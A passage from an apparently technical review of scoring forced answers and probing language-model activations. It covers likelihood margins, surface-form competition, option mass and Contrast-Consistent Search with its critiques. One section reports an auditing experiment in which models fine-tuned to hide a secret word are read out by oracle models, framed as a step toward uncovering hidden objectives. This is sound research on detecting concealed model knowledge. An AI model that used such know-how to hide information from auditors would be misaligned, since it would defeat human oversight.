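where the plus sign marks the correct answer and the minus sign the incorrect one. The average ratio of the two lengths stayed within 3% of 1. The directions separated, however. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 1.00 at the embedding layer to 0.68 about a third of the way through LLaMA-2 13B, and to 0.65 halfway through Mistral 7B. Marín concludes that models separate correct from incorrect answers by rotation and not by changes in length.

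The pattern is less distinctive than it sounds, because unrelated vectors would also appear to "rotate" without changing length. If the vectors for the query and the two answers are perpendicular and equal in length, subtracting the query vector from each answer vector gives displacements of equal length with a cosine of 0.5. An average length ratio near 1 also doesn't mean that the lengths matched for each query, since ratios above and below 1 can offset each other.

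The neutral queries are a better test. Marín reasoned that if the activations for the two answers did not diverge on these queries, the forcing itself could not be the cause, but they did diverge. In LLaMA-2 13B, their similarity fell to 0.59 on neutral queries, compared with 0.49 on queries that needed a specialised fact. This difference is statistically significant, so factual content may contribute something, but most of the drop occurred without it.

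The values at the embedding layer suggest a problem with the description of the experiment. Marín states that each answer is a single token and that the reading comes from the last token of the text. Different words have different starting vectors, so the cosine at the embedding layer should be below 1, but the paper reports 1.00, with probe accuracy at chance. A probe may learn little from words that rarely recur, so the experiment as described could still produce chance accuracy, but it could not produce that cosine.

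The examples printed in the paper offer a likely explanation, because all of them are whole sentences that end in a full stop. For a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the correct answer recommends acetaminophen and explains that aspirin increases the risk of bleeding. The incorrect answer recommends aspirin as the standard treatment for headaches. If the model processed these texts in full, the last token was a full stop in both runs, which would produce both odd values.

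In that case Marín was reading a shared token after the candidate, which is a reasonable place to read. But the candidates then differ in much more than one word, including their length and the quality of their reasons. The probes, whose accuracy peaked at 0.74 to 0.85 within the Llama family, may have detected some of those differences. Such differences may also explain Marín's finding that models attend more to factually important words when the answer is correct. For a question about bonds, the important words include "default" and "inappropriate", which appear in the correct answer but not in the query or the incorrect answer.

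Marín's most striking result comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to activations from earlier layers. The ratio $\kappa$ compares the resulting scores for the correct token, $z^{+}$, and the incorrect one, $z^{-}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{e^{z^{+}}}{e^{z^{+}} + e^{z^{-}}}.$$

After an incorrect answer, $\kappa$ fell to 0.08 in the late layers of LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, meaning the incorrect token was about 11.5 times as probable as the correct one. The first version of the paper calls this active suppression of the correct answer. But after a correct answer, $\kappa$ rose to between 0.77 and 0.90. The lens assigned a higher probability to whichever answer the text already contained, and a general tendency to repeat recent words would have the same effect.

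In the first version, Qwen2 1.5B showed none of these effects, and its probe accuracy and $\kappa$ were both 0.50. The revision attributes this failure to tokenisation, whereas Marín had first suggested that factual processing emerges somewhere between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters. If both answers begin with the same token and the code compares only first tokens, $z^{+}$ equals $z^{-}$, and the formula gives a $\kappa$ of exactly 0.50 at every layer. Comparing the token lists beforehand would have revealed the problem.

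Marín also looked for a layer that causes the difference, using activation patching, which copies the activation at one layer from the correct run into the incorrect run and measures how much of the correct token's score returns, from 0 for none to 1 for all. LLaMA-2 13B averaged about zero at every depth. Mistral 7B averaged 0.32 on queries that needed a specialised fact and −0.06 on neutral ones, with a standard deviation of almost 1. Marín excluded StableLM-2 1.6B, whose average reached an impossible 1.38 on one group of queries because the code had copied activations from the wrong layer.

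As Marín acknowledges, this null result is consistent with either a cause spread over many layers or a local one that the method missed. The late-layer values are also puzzling. Copying the whole activation shortly before the output, at the position where the model computes the score, should restore most of that score because little computation remains. Perhaps the copy went to a different position, or the scale was too noisy for the recovery to show.

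Marín did not run a random-token control, which would force an arbitrary word in place of the incorrect answer. If $\kappa$ also moved towards the arbitrary word, repetition would explain the movement better than the rejection of a false claim.

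## Comparing the likelihoods of the candidates

Marín's $\kappa$ compares one token from each of two answers, but a forced run gives a probability for every token of the candidate. Researchers can compare candidates by these probabilities without fitting a probe or choosing a layer. They still have to decide how to combine the probabilities and which candidates to list, and either decision can change the result.

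### From token probabilities to a score

Let $c$ be the text before the answer, and let the candidate $a$ consist of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability that random sampling would produce the candidate. Researchers usually add the logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking and avoids very small numbers:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid c, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

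Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability per token:

$$\bar{S}(a) = \frac{S(a)}{n}.$$

The *likelihood margin* between two candidates is

$$m(a,b) = S(a) - S(b),$$

which is positive when the model prefers $a$. The same subtraction works with means. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, use the mean version for models that take images as well as text. They show a model a new image and subtract the score of the answer that fitted the old image from the score of the answer that fits the new one.

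Renormalisation turns the scores for a set of candidates $C$ into shares that add up to 1:

$$Q(a) = \frac{e^{S(a)}}{\sum_{b \in C} e^{S(b)}}.$$

The sum and the mean can pick different answers. Suppose the question is "What is the official capital of Sri Lanka?" and the model gives these made-up probabilities:

| Candidate | Token probabilities | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombo | 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
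| Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte | 0.1, then 0.9 three times | −2.62 | −0.65 |
| Ulaanbaatar | 0.005, then 0.99 five times | −5.35 | −0.89 |

Colombo has the highest sum, with a share of 0.79 after renormalising. Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte, the correct answer, has the highest mean, but this is because the rest of the name is easy to predict after the first token. The capital of Mongolia has a higher mean than Colombo for the same reason. Summing penalises long answers, while averaging favours those with predictable endings. If all candidates have the same number of tokens, both methods give the same ranking.

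With the sum, "New York" can also never score below "New York City", because any text that starts with the longer name starts with the shorter one too. Appending the end-of-reply token to each candidate fixes this, because the score then includes the probability that the reply stops there.

For one-token candidates, which a single run can score without forcing, the margin is very simple, because both probabilities have the same denominator and it cancels:

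$$m(\text{yes},\text{no}) = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = h \cdot (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}).$$

Here $h$ is the final activation after the model's last rescaling step, and $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the weight vectors the model uses to score the two words. He, Shen and colleagues write the margin in this form in *Learning to Read Out* (2026). The margin is a linear probe whose weights come from the model's own output step instead of labelled examples.

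This helps explain how a fitted probe can succeed where the margin fails, as in Ding and Zhang's experiment. The activations may separate the two answers along a direction nearly orthogonal to $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$. He et al. observed such a gap in Pythia-6.9B after 512 of its 143,000 training steps. A probe could nearly always tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the margin between "is" and "are" was still at chance. By the end of training, the gap on these simple sentences had closed.

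### Competition between surface forms

Suppose a model has to name the cause of a patient's chest pain. It gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" a probability of 0.2 each, "MI" and "a heart attack" 0.1 each, and "heartburn" 0.25. The four names for a heart attack have a total probability of 0.6, but a researcher who compares only "heart attack" with "heartburn" will conclude that the model prefers heartburn.

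Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). The probabilities of all the strings a model might write sum to one, so every other string takes some probability away from the one the researcher scores. Some of these strings express the same answer, and others are generic phrases that don't answer the question. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the supposed cause, and that the gap between scoring rules then disappeared.

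Renormalising doesn't solve the problem of synonyms. It divides every candidate's probability by the same number, so "heartburn" still beats "heart attack", now by 0.56 to 0.44. A fixed list that leaves out generic phrases prevents them from winning, but how much that helps depends on how often they would otherwise win.

### Finding the secret word

In the experiments of Torrielli and colleagues, generic phrases won very often. Each of the 20 target models had been fine-tuned to hint at a different word without ever writing it. The researchers gave the target a message such as "Hint me" and recorded its activations at the last ten tokens. They rescaled these activations and added them to the oracle's own activations at ten placeholder tokens. They then asked the oracle a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

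Each oracle completed 6,000 trials, with 100 messages and three questions for each of the 20 words. It never received the target's text. Without the target's activations, its input would have been the same for every word, so its accuracy could not have exceeded one in twenty.

In the free-text condition, the oracle generated a reply by greedy decoding, and the first of the 20 words to appear in it counted as the answer. A reply containing none of the 20 words counted as wrong. In the forced-choice condition, the researchers forced each word as the oracle's answer, summed the log-probabilities of the word's tokens, and renormalised across all 20.

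| Oracle | Free-text accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy where a free-text reply named none of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 32% |

Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text replies named none of the 20 words. The oracle instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the improvement to surface-form competition, and the last column supports this explanation, since guessing from the list would have been right only 5% of the time. The oracle's probabilities therefore held information about the secret word that its replies did not contain.

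For the first three oracles, these recovered cases account for almost all of the improvement. For Gemma-3-27B, they should have added about 18 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 12. Forced choice must therefore have missed the word in about 6% of all trials, even though free text had found it in those trials.

In forced choice, the winning word's renormalised share was also a useful measure of confidence. It was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one in 92% to 96% of random pairings, depending on the oracle, compared with 67% to 91% for the probability of the word in the free-text reply. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of the forced-choice answers, at least 90% were correct on every oracle.

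Confidence scores can rank answers well and still be too high or too low. The expected calibration error measures this mismatch by grouping answers of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Forced choice had an error of 0.08 to 0.13, which is fairly good, but on each oracle some other method had a lower error.

The researchers also asked the oracles how confident they were. When the oracles wrote a number from 0 to 100, it was nearly always high, and Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" in essentially every trial. The researchers then forced each of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and used the probability of "very high" as the confidence score. "Very high" was the most probable label almost every time, so the chosen label would have been as uninformative as the written number. But the probability of "very high" varied, and it ranked correct answers above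 wrong ones in 64% to 81% of pairings, compared with 40% to 53% for the written number.

Someone checking a model for a hidden objective usually has no list of candidates to score, and Torrielli and colleagues call this the most important case for auditing. Their evidence also covers only one kind of secret, and all four oracles come from the same training recipe.

The experiment forced each of the 20 candidate answers in the oracle. The target model processed only the message, so its activations were identical for every candidate. The results show that forcing candidate answers can recover information from an oracle whose free-text replies fail. They provide no evidence about how forcing an answer on a model affects that model's own activations.

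### A score for the wrong question

A likelihood comparison always ranks the candidates, even if the model was about to write something else. Guo and colleagues found a case where this made the scores useless. Their prompt contained a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on that passage. The question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only the note would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

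The researchers scored these five numbers at the first token of the reply, but the models usually began by answering the quoted question. In one example from Qwen3-4B, "A" had a probability of almost exactly 1, while the five numbers had a combined probability of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$. When the model was allowed to generate its reply, it wrote "A", followed by "50" on the next line. The model's most probable first token was an answer letter for 118 prompts in a set of 120.

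Option mass reveals the problem. Guo and colleagues compute it as

$$\mu(c) = \sum_{t \in F} P(t \mid c),$$

where $F$ is the set of first tokens of the permitted answers, with each token counted once. The median over the 120 prompts was about $10^{-15}$. Renormalising hides this completely. If two options have probabilities of $3 \times 10^{-12}$ and $1 \times 10^{-12}$, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, exactly as if their probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.2.

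To test whether the scores were informative, the researchers turned the five shares into a forecast by averaging the numbers, weighted by those shares. They compared the forecasts with whether a model that had seen only the note answered correctly. Across 240 passages and three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the AUROC averaged 0.4929, no better than chance.

Starting the reply with the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about" and scoring the same five numbers at the next token improved the forecasts, raising the average AUC to 0.6152. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.045 to 0.199, so an improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. For the 14-billion-parameter model alone, the interval includes zero. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 0.5231 to 0.6044. On a second reading of the Qwen3 passages, the stem "Number:" worked equally well, which suggests that the position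 mattered more than the wording.

Even the improved forecasts had an average squared error of 0.2544, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. They ranked the passages somewhat better than chance, but their values were not reliable as probabilities.

The stem raised the median option mass from below one half to above it on all nine models tested this way. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from almost zero to 0.9994. Asking the model not to answer the quoted question, and putting markers around it, worked much less well. Option mass stayed below one half on 43 of 64 prompts, compared with 2 of 64 with the stem.

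A high option mass does not guarantee a good score. Deleting the instruction to answer A, B, C or D restored nearly all the option mass on the Qwen3 models, but the AUC, averaged over these models and Llama, was 0.049 lower than with the stem.

Ranking the passages by the number each model wrote after answering the quoted question was worse than ranking them by the stem, by 0.077 on the same average. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages, so its written forecast could hardly distinguish one passage from another. The probabilities of all five candidates contained more information than the one number it wrote.

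### One candidate's probability is not enough

Guo and colleagues found a related failure in lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating how uncertain a language model is. One of its methods, P(True), gives the model a question and a proposed answer and prompts it to label the answer "(A) True" or "(B) False". The library uses the log-probability of "True" as the model's confidence in the answer.

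With their reasoning mode off, the Qwen3 models rarely started an answer with "True" or "False". They usually started with an answer letter on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, and with the label "(A" or "(B" on open trivia questions from TriviaQA. The median option mass of "True" and "False" was at most $5.1 \times 10^{-8}$ on both datasets in all three models.

The researchers tested how well several scores ranked the models' correct answers above their wrong ones. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the three models, with 500 questions in each dataset.

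| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| "True" alone, as in the library | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" renormalised against "False", in the same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" renormalised against "(B", in the same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "A" renormalised against "B", after an answer stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

Adding the second candidate was enough to recover the signal, even though the model was not about to write either word. The reason is probably a version of the item effect from the worked example with the four items. If $\mu$ is the combined probability of "True" and "False", then

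$$\log P(\text{True}) = \log \mu + \log Q(\text{True}).$$

The first term depends on the total probability of these two words, and the second on how that probability is split between them. When $\mu$ is tiny, it can vary by several orders of magnitude between questions, and the first term can then outweigh the second. Renormalising over the two words removes the first term.

Variation in $\mu$ could even reverse the ranking. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the library's score had an AUROC of 0.185, so wrong answers usually scored higher than correct ones. Perhaps the model put more probability on the label "(A" when it was confident, leaving less for "True".

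There was no clear difference between using the answer stem and renormalising in place on either dataset. On TriviaQA, both scores beat all 14 of the library's default methods for single answers. But the forecasts in the previous experiment came from renormalised scores too, and they were no better than chance until the researchers added a stem. A low option mass is therefore a warning, and the only way to tell whether the renormalised score is still useful is to compare it with known outcomes.

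### Pairs and token forms

A candidate can score higher than the alternative on every item without ever being the model's most probable output. He et al. use *contrast accuracy*, the share of items on which the correct answer scores higher than one wrong alternative, and point out that it leaves out every other token in the vocabulary. The *rank-1 rate* is stricter because it counts only items where the correct token is the most probable in the whole vocabulary. If the correct answer always had a probability of 0.02, the alternative 0.01 and some third token 0.9, contrast accuracy would be 100% and the rank-1 rate would be zero.

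Scores can also be wrong because researchers overlook some forms of a token. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained models to give the same multiple-choice answer with and without a hint from the user. They initially scored each answer by its probability at the first token, adding the probabilities of, for example, "B" with and without a leading space. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often replied "(B)", and its tokeniser has a single token for "(B", so the sum left out that token's probability.

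Because of the missing token, the scores disagreed with the generated answers on 6.9% of prompts for the original model, 19.7% after one kind of training, and 11.6% after another. With the first kind, the error also made the model appear to follow misleading hints of unfamiliar types more often than before, although its generated answers showed no such increase.

Adding the missing tokens did not fully solve the problem. If "B" and "(B" each have a probability of 0.2 and "C" has 0.3, B has the higher total, 0.4, but greedy decoding produces "C". Gupta and colleagues therefore scored each letter by its most probable form, and the selected letters matched the generated answers on at least 99% of test prompts for all 24 versions of the Llama model.

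Summing the probabilities of an answer's forms is still reasonable for measuring the answer's total probability, as in the heart attack example, but taking the most probable form is better for predicting the output of greedy decoding.

Forms can also share a first token. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, a rating prompt ended without a space, so the researchers put a space before each of the five permitted ratings. On Qwen3-4B, this raised the option mass from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But the tokeniser made the space a separate token, so all five ratings began with the same token and every text got the same score despite the high option mass.

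## Learning a truth direction from yes and no pairs

Burns and colleagues built Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on forced pairs. The method searches for probe weights that put the two answers to each question in opposite classes, without taking the weights from the model's output step or learning them from labelled examples. Later researchers showed that directions unrelated to truth can also meet this condition.

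### How the method works

CCS starts from two forced runs per question, one with "Yes" and one with "No", and takes one activation from the last token of each text. The researcher averages all the "yes" activations and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "no" activations:

$$\tilde{h}_{i,\text{yes}} = h_{i,\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \tilde{h}_{i,\text{no}} = h_{i,\text{no}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

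A linear probe then turns each centred activation into a probability that the text is true, written $p_{\text{yes}}$ for the text ending in "Yes" and $p_{\text{no}}$ for the text ending in "No". These are not the language model's probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No".

For a clear-cut question, exactly one of the two texts is true, so the two numbers should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalises any departure from this:

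$$L_{\text{cons}} = (p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2.$$

A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this perfectly and be useless. The confidence loss discourages that by pushing the smaller number towards 0:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2.$$

An optimiser adjusts the probe's weights and bias to minimise the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates that "yes" is correct,

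$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_{\text{yes}} + (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right],$$

and took a result above 0.5 as "yes".

The losses don't determine which side of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues computed the test accuracy both ways and reported the higher one, so they used labels at this last step. They also describe a way to identify the true side without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the side it falls on is the false side. This works only if the model represents the truth of joined statements.

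The four items from the earlier worked example show what affects the losses. Their "yes" readings were 4, 4, 5 and 5 (mean 4.5), and their "no" readings were −1, 3, 0 and 4 (mean 1.5). Suppose the probe has a weight of 1 and a bias of 0.

| Item | Centred "yes" | Centred "no" | $p_{\text{yes}}$ | $p_{\text{no}}$ | Average $\tilde{p}$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
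| B (false) | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| C (true) | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| D (false) | +0.5 | +2.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The averages classify all four items correctly, but the mean loss is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from always outputting 0.5. The loss is high because the item effects push both probabilities for an item in the same direction. A reading with the same match effect and no item effects would give centred values of +1 and −1, probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and a loss of 0.07. The consistency loss therefore steers the probe away from item effects, much as subtracting one reading from the other removes them.

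### What the centring removes

Without the centring, a probe could reach a loss of zero by outputting 1 for every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 for every text that ends in "No". These outputs would be perfectly consistent and confident but contain no information about any question.

Subtracting the two averages separately removes any effect of "Yes" and "No" that is the same for every item, which in the example is the 3-point gap between the words. If a word's effect varies from item to item, part of it remains, and this remainder causes much of the trouble that later researchers found. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the centred activations, but they describe this as less important.

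### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, published between 2019 and 2021, on ten datasets. They excluded one model, T0, from the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. They compared their method with the model's own choice between the two labels, using a threshold that made the model choose each label half of the time. The threshold alone raised the average accuracy of the model's choices from 62.8% to 67.2%.

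| Method | Five-model average | GPT-J | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's preference, balanced | 67.2% | 56.0% | 80.4% |
| CCS | 71.2% | 61.7% | 82.1% |
| First principal component of the differences | 70.1% | 60.8% | 78.8% |
| Search for a two-cluster direction | 70.2% | 61.9% | 80.0% |
| Probe fitted with labels | 83.7% | 78.1% | 89.8% |

CCS scored 4 points higher on average than the models' preferred answers, and its score varied about half as much across prompt wordings. It scored 12.5 points lower than a probe fitted with labels, so the activations held much information that CCS missed. CCS did poorly on GPT-J, the only one of the six models that predicts each token from the earlier ones, as current chat models do.

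To test whether CCS depended on the model's outputs being good, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers in front of each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of the answers UnifiedQA preferred fell to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at 83.8%. But most of the other models were hardly affected, and a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. CCS's accuracy did fall with the absurd answers, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer.

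A test on DeBERTa gives better evidence that CCS can find something other than the model's output. The prompt named the sentiment before the Amazon review, so both texts in a pair ended with the same word. At that last token, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while the model's output scores for "positive" and "negative" reached 71.6%.

### The pairs or the loss

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In the table of results, PCA on the differences between centred "yes" and "no" activations scored only 1.1 points below CCS, although it used no consistency or confidence loss. A search for the direction along which the differences form two clusters did equally well. These results are awkward for the theory behind CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Emmons with the conclusion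 that the pairs account for most of the performance and the CCS loss for very little.

Part of the explanation is algebraic. Let $a$ and $b$ be the centred "yes" and "no" readings along some direction. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, write the variance of their difference as

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = E[a^2] + E[b^2] - 2E[ab].$$

The first two terms are large when readings lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two readings in a pair have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on the differences therefore favours nearly the same directions as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more items than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

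In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each loss in turn on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss. When they used only the consistency loss but blocked the trivial solution in which every output is 0.5, the range was 58% to 74%, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent that solution. Their explanation is that a direction along which the activations barely vary is automatically consistent, since all its outputs are close to 0.5. The confidence loss favours directions with more variation, and in a well-made set of pairs the truth direction is usually one of these.

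Emmons's conclusion depends on the read position. At the answer token, PCA came close to CCS on most of Schouten and Bloem's datasets. At the full stop after the answer, PCA fell to 51% on statements about the locations of cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on comparisons, while the median CCS run scored between 92% and 98%. The differences still contained the information, but not along the direction of greatest variation. The second principal component reached 97% on cities and 92% on reviews, and the fourth reached 94% on comparisons. The choice of method therefore matters more at a shared token after the candidate than at the candidate itself.

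### Why other features fit the loss

Burns and colleagues had motivated CCS by arguing that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss itself gives no support to that argument. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, for example whether it contains the letter "z", and let $g$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe could output $p_{\text{yes}} = g$ and $p_{\text{no}} = 1 - g$. Then

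$$L_{\text{cons}} = (g + 1 - g - 1)^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min(g,\, 1-g)^2 = 0,$$

and the averaged answer $\tilde{p}$ equals $g$. The loss is as low as it can be, but the probe detects a letter.

Their second theorem extends this to probes with imperfect loss. Choose any set of questions and replace both probabilities for each of them by one minus their value. The sum $p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1$ only changes sign, so the consistency loss stays the same, while the answers to those questions flip. Any probe can therefore become any other classifier at no cost. For the confidence loss to stay the same as well, Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that accepts values near 1 as well as near 0:

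$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}},\, 1-p_{\text{yes}},\, 1-p_{\text{no}})^2.$$

The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they don't show that a linear probe can express those functions or that an optimiser would find them. Linearity is a restriction for forced pairs because the question is identical in both runs. A property of the question alone therefore tends to move both readings the same way, which the consistency loss penalises. A linear probe can follow the letter "z" only if the letter changes the answer word's effect on the activations.

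Laurito and colleagues describe how such interactions can survive the centring. Suppose half of the texts end in the word "Banana" and the other half in "Shed". Along some direction, changing the answer from "negative" to "positive" raises the reading by 4 in the "Banana" texts and by 2 in the "Shed" texts. The average difference is 3, so centring leaves two clusters, with +1 for every "Banana" pair and −1 for every "Shed" pair. If truth contributes less than 1 along its own direction, the random word is then the most prominent contrast in the data.

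### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with three models and three datasets. In the clearest case, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random after the label. CCS and PCA classified sentiment well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the words were included. PCA instead separated the "Banana" texts from the "Shed" texts, and so did many of the 50 CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy. The runs differed only in their random starting weights.

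A more natural version of the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review before the answer. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the probe may only have detected whether two words matched, because "positive" or "negative" appeared once in Alice's opinion and once in the forced answer. The result therefore does not establish that the methods found a representation of what Alice believes.

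In another experiment, Alice's opinion was implicit. The prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company, and included a few examples. Nearly half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla then matched her wrong answers on company texts and gave correct answers on other texts. PCA stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the CCS effect on three other models, so it is the weakest of the three results.

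The size of the distraction also depended on the model. The instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the random words than the untuned T5, and the methods tracked Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times. In Laurito and colleagues' experiments with more recent models, a stated opinion often misled CCS, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

Probes fitted with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, including those with distracting text, so the truth could still be read from the activations. The failures came from choosing a direction without labels when several directions in the data fitted the loss.

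### Random directions and redundant ones

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested CCS probes with their random starting weights, before any optimisation, to see how much of the method's accuracy comes from fitting the probe. These random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Choosing the better of the two signs guarantees at least 50%, and if true and false pairs lie far apart, many arbitrary directions will partly separate them. An accuracy of 75% on such a dataset is therefore no evidence that a method has found anything.

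In the comments, Burns objected to Roger's summary that CCS was better than random "but not by a huge margin". Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Both points are sound, because the random probes change the baseline and CCS still beats it.

They disagreed more about whether the direction is unique. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, each time forcing the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When he fitted the probes on all datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly across 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. He concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it may be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

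Burns replied that perpendicular directions need not represent different features. Suppose every true pair has the value +1 in each of 20 coordinates and every false pair has −1. Each coordinate then classifies the pairs perfectly, so 20 perpendicular directions all make the same predictions. One of Roger's own experiments fits this account. When he removed the single direction that joins the average true activation to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and probes fitted with labels fell to about 50%. The 20 directions seem more likely to each capture part of the same separation between true and false pairs than to represent 20 different notions of truth, but only comparing their predictions on new kinds of question would settle this.

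Removing a CCS direction from the activations does not remove the information about truth, so a researcher who deletes that direction and sees no change in the model's answers has learned very little about whether the model uses that information.

Roger also found that CCS often fitted its training pairs too closely. On new pairs, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe would get by outputting 0.4 for everything:

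$$0.4^2 + (0.4 + 0.4 - 1)^2 = 0.2.$$

Many of these probes scored both the "yes" text and the "no" text as true, or both as false, yet still classified most questions correctly after averaging. The worked example above also has good accuracy and poor loss. A researcher can use such a probe's outputs to rank answers, but should not read them as probabilities of truth.

On GPT-J, adding a full stop after the answer changed nothing, but adding "That's right!" made CCS much worse at the last layer. Reading activations eight layers earlier largely avoided the problem. Roger suggests that the last layer mainly keeps information used to predict the next token, though he could not explain why probes fitted with labels still worked there.

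### Unbalanced labels

As in the worked example, centring removes the truth signal if "yes" is the correct answer to every question. Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset, so this problem could not appear in their results. Balancing a dataset requires labels, which CCS is meant to work without.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* measures the effect of imbalance by leaving out examples with one of the labels. Performance dropped considerably on film reviews once the split reached 20 to 80, and on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, at 10 to 90. On the film reviews, AUROC fell along with accuracy. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the probe had probably found a worse direction and not just a misplaced threshold.

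Moderate imbalance may therefore do little harm, but some important uses are far from balanced. The post gives the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the correct answer should nearly always be "no".

### Centring within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a way to correct for the distracting words. They average the "yes" and "no" activations of each pair, which cancels most of what distinguishes the two answers and leaves what they have in common, such as the word "Banana" at the end. A clustering algorithm groups the pairs by these averages. They then centre and rescale the "yes" and "no" activations separately within each group. In the example above, this would subtract a difference of 4 from the "Banana" pairs and 2 from the "Shed" pairs, removing the word's effect.

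On Mistral-7B, the repair recovered much of the lost accuracy:

| Distraction in the film reviews | Method | Ordinary centring | Centring within clusters | Probe fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Centring within clusters did not make CCS less sensitive to the prompt. Laurito and colleagues asked the model to judge claims under a plain prompt and under one that described a careful Professor Smith. CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. With centring, it scored 65% and 76%. This experiment had no inserted feature for centring to remove. The instructions themselves seem to have changed how clearly the activations separated true claims from false ones, whereas probes fitted with labels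 scored 81% under both prompts.

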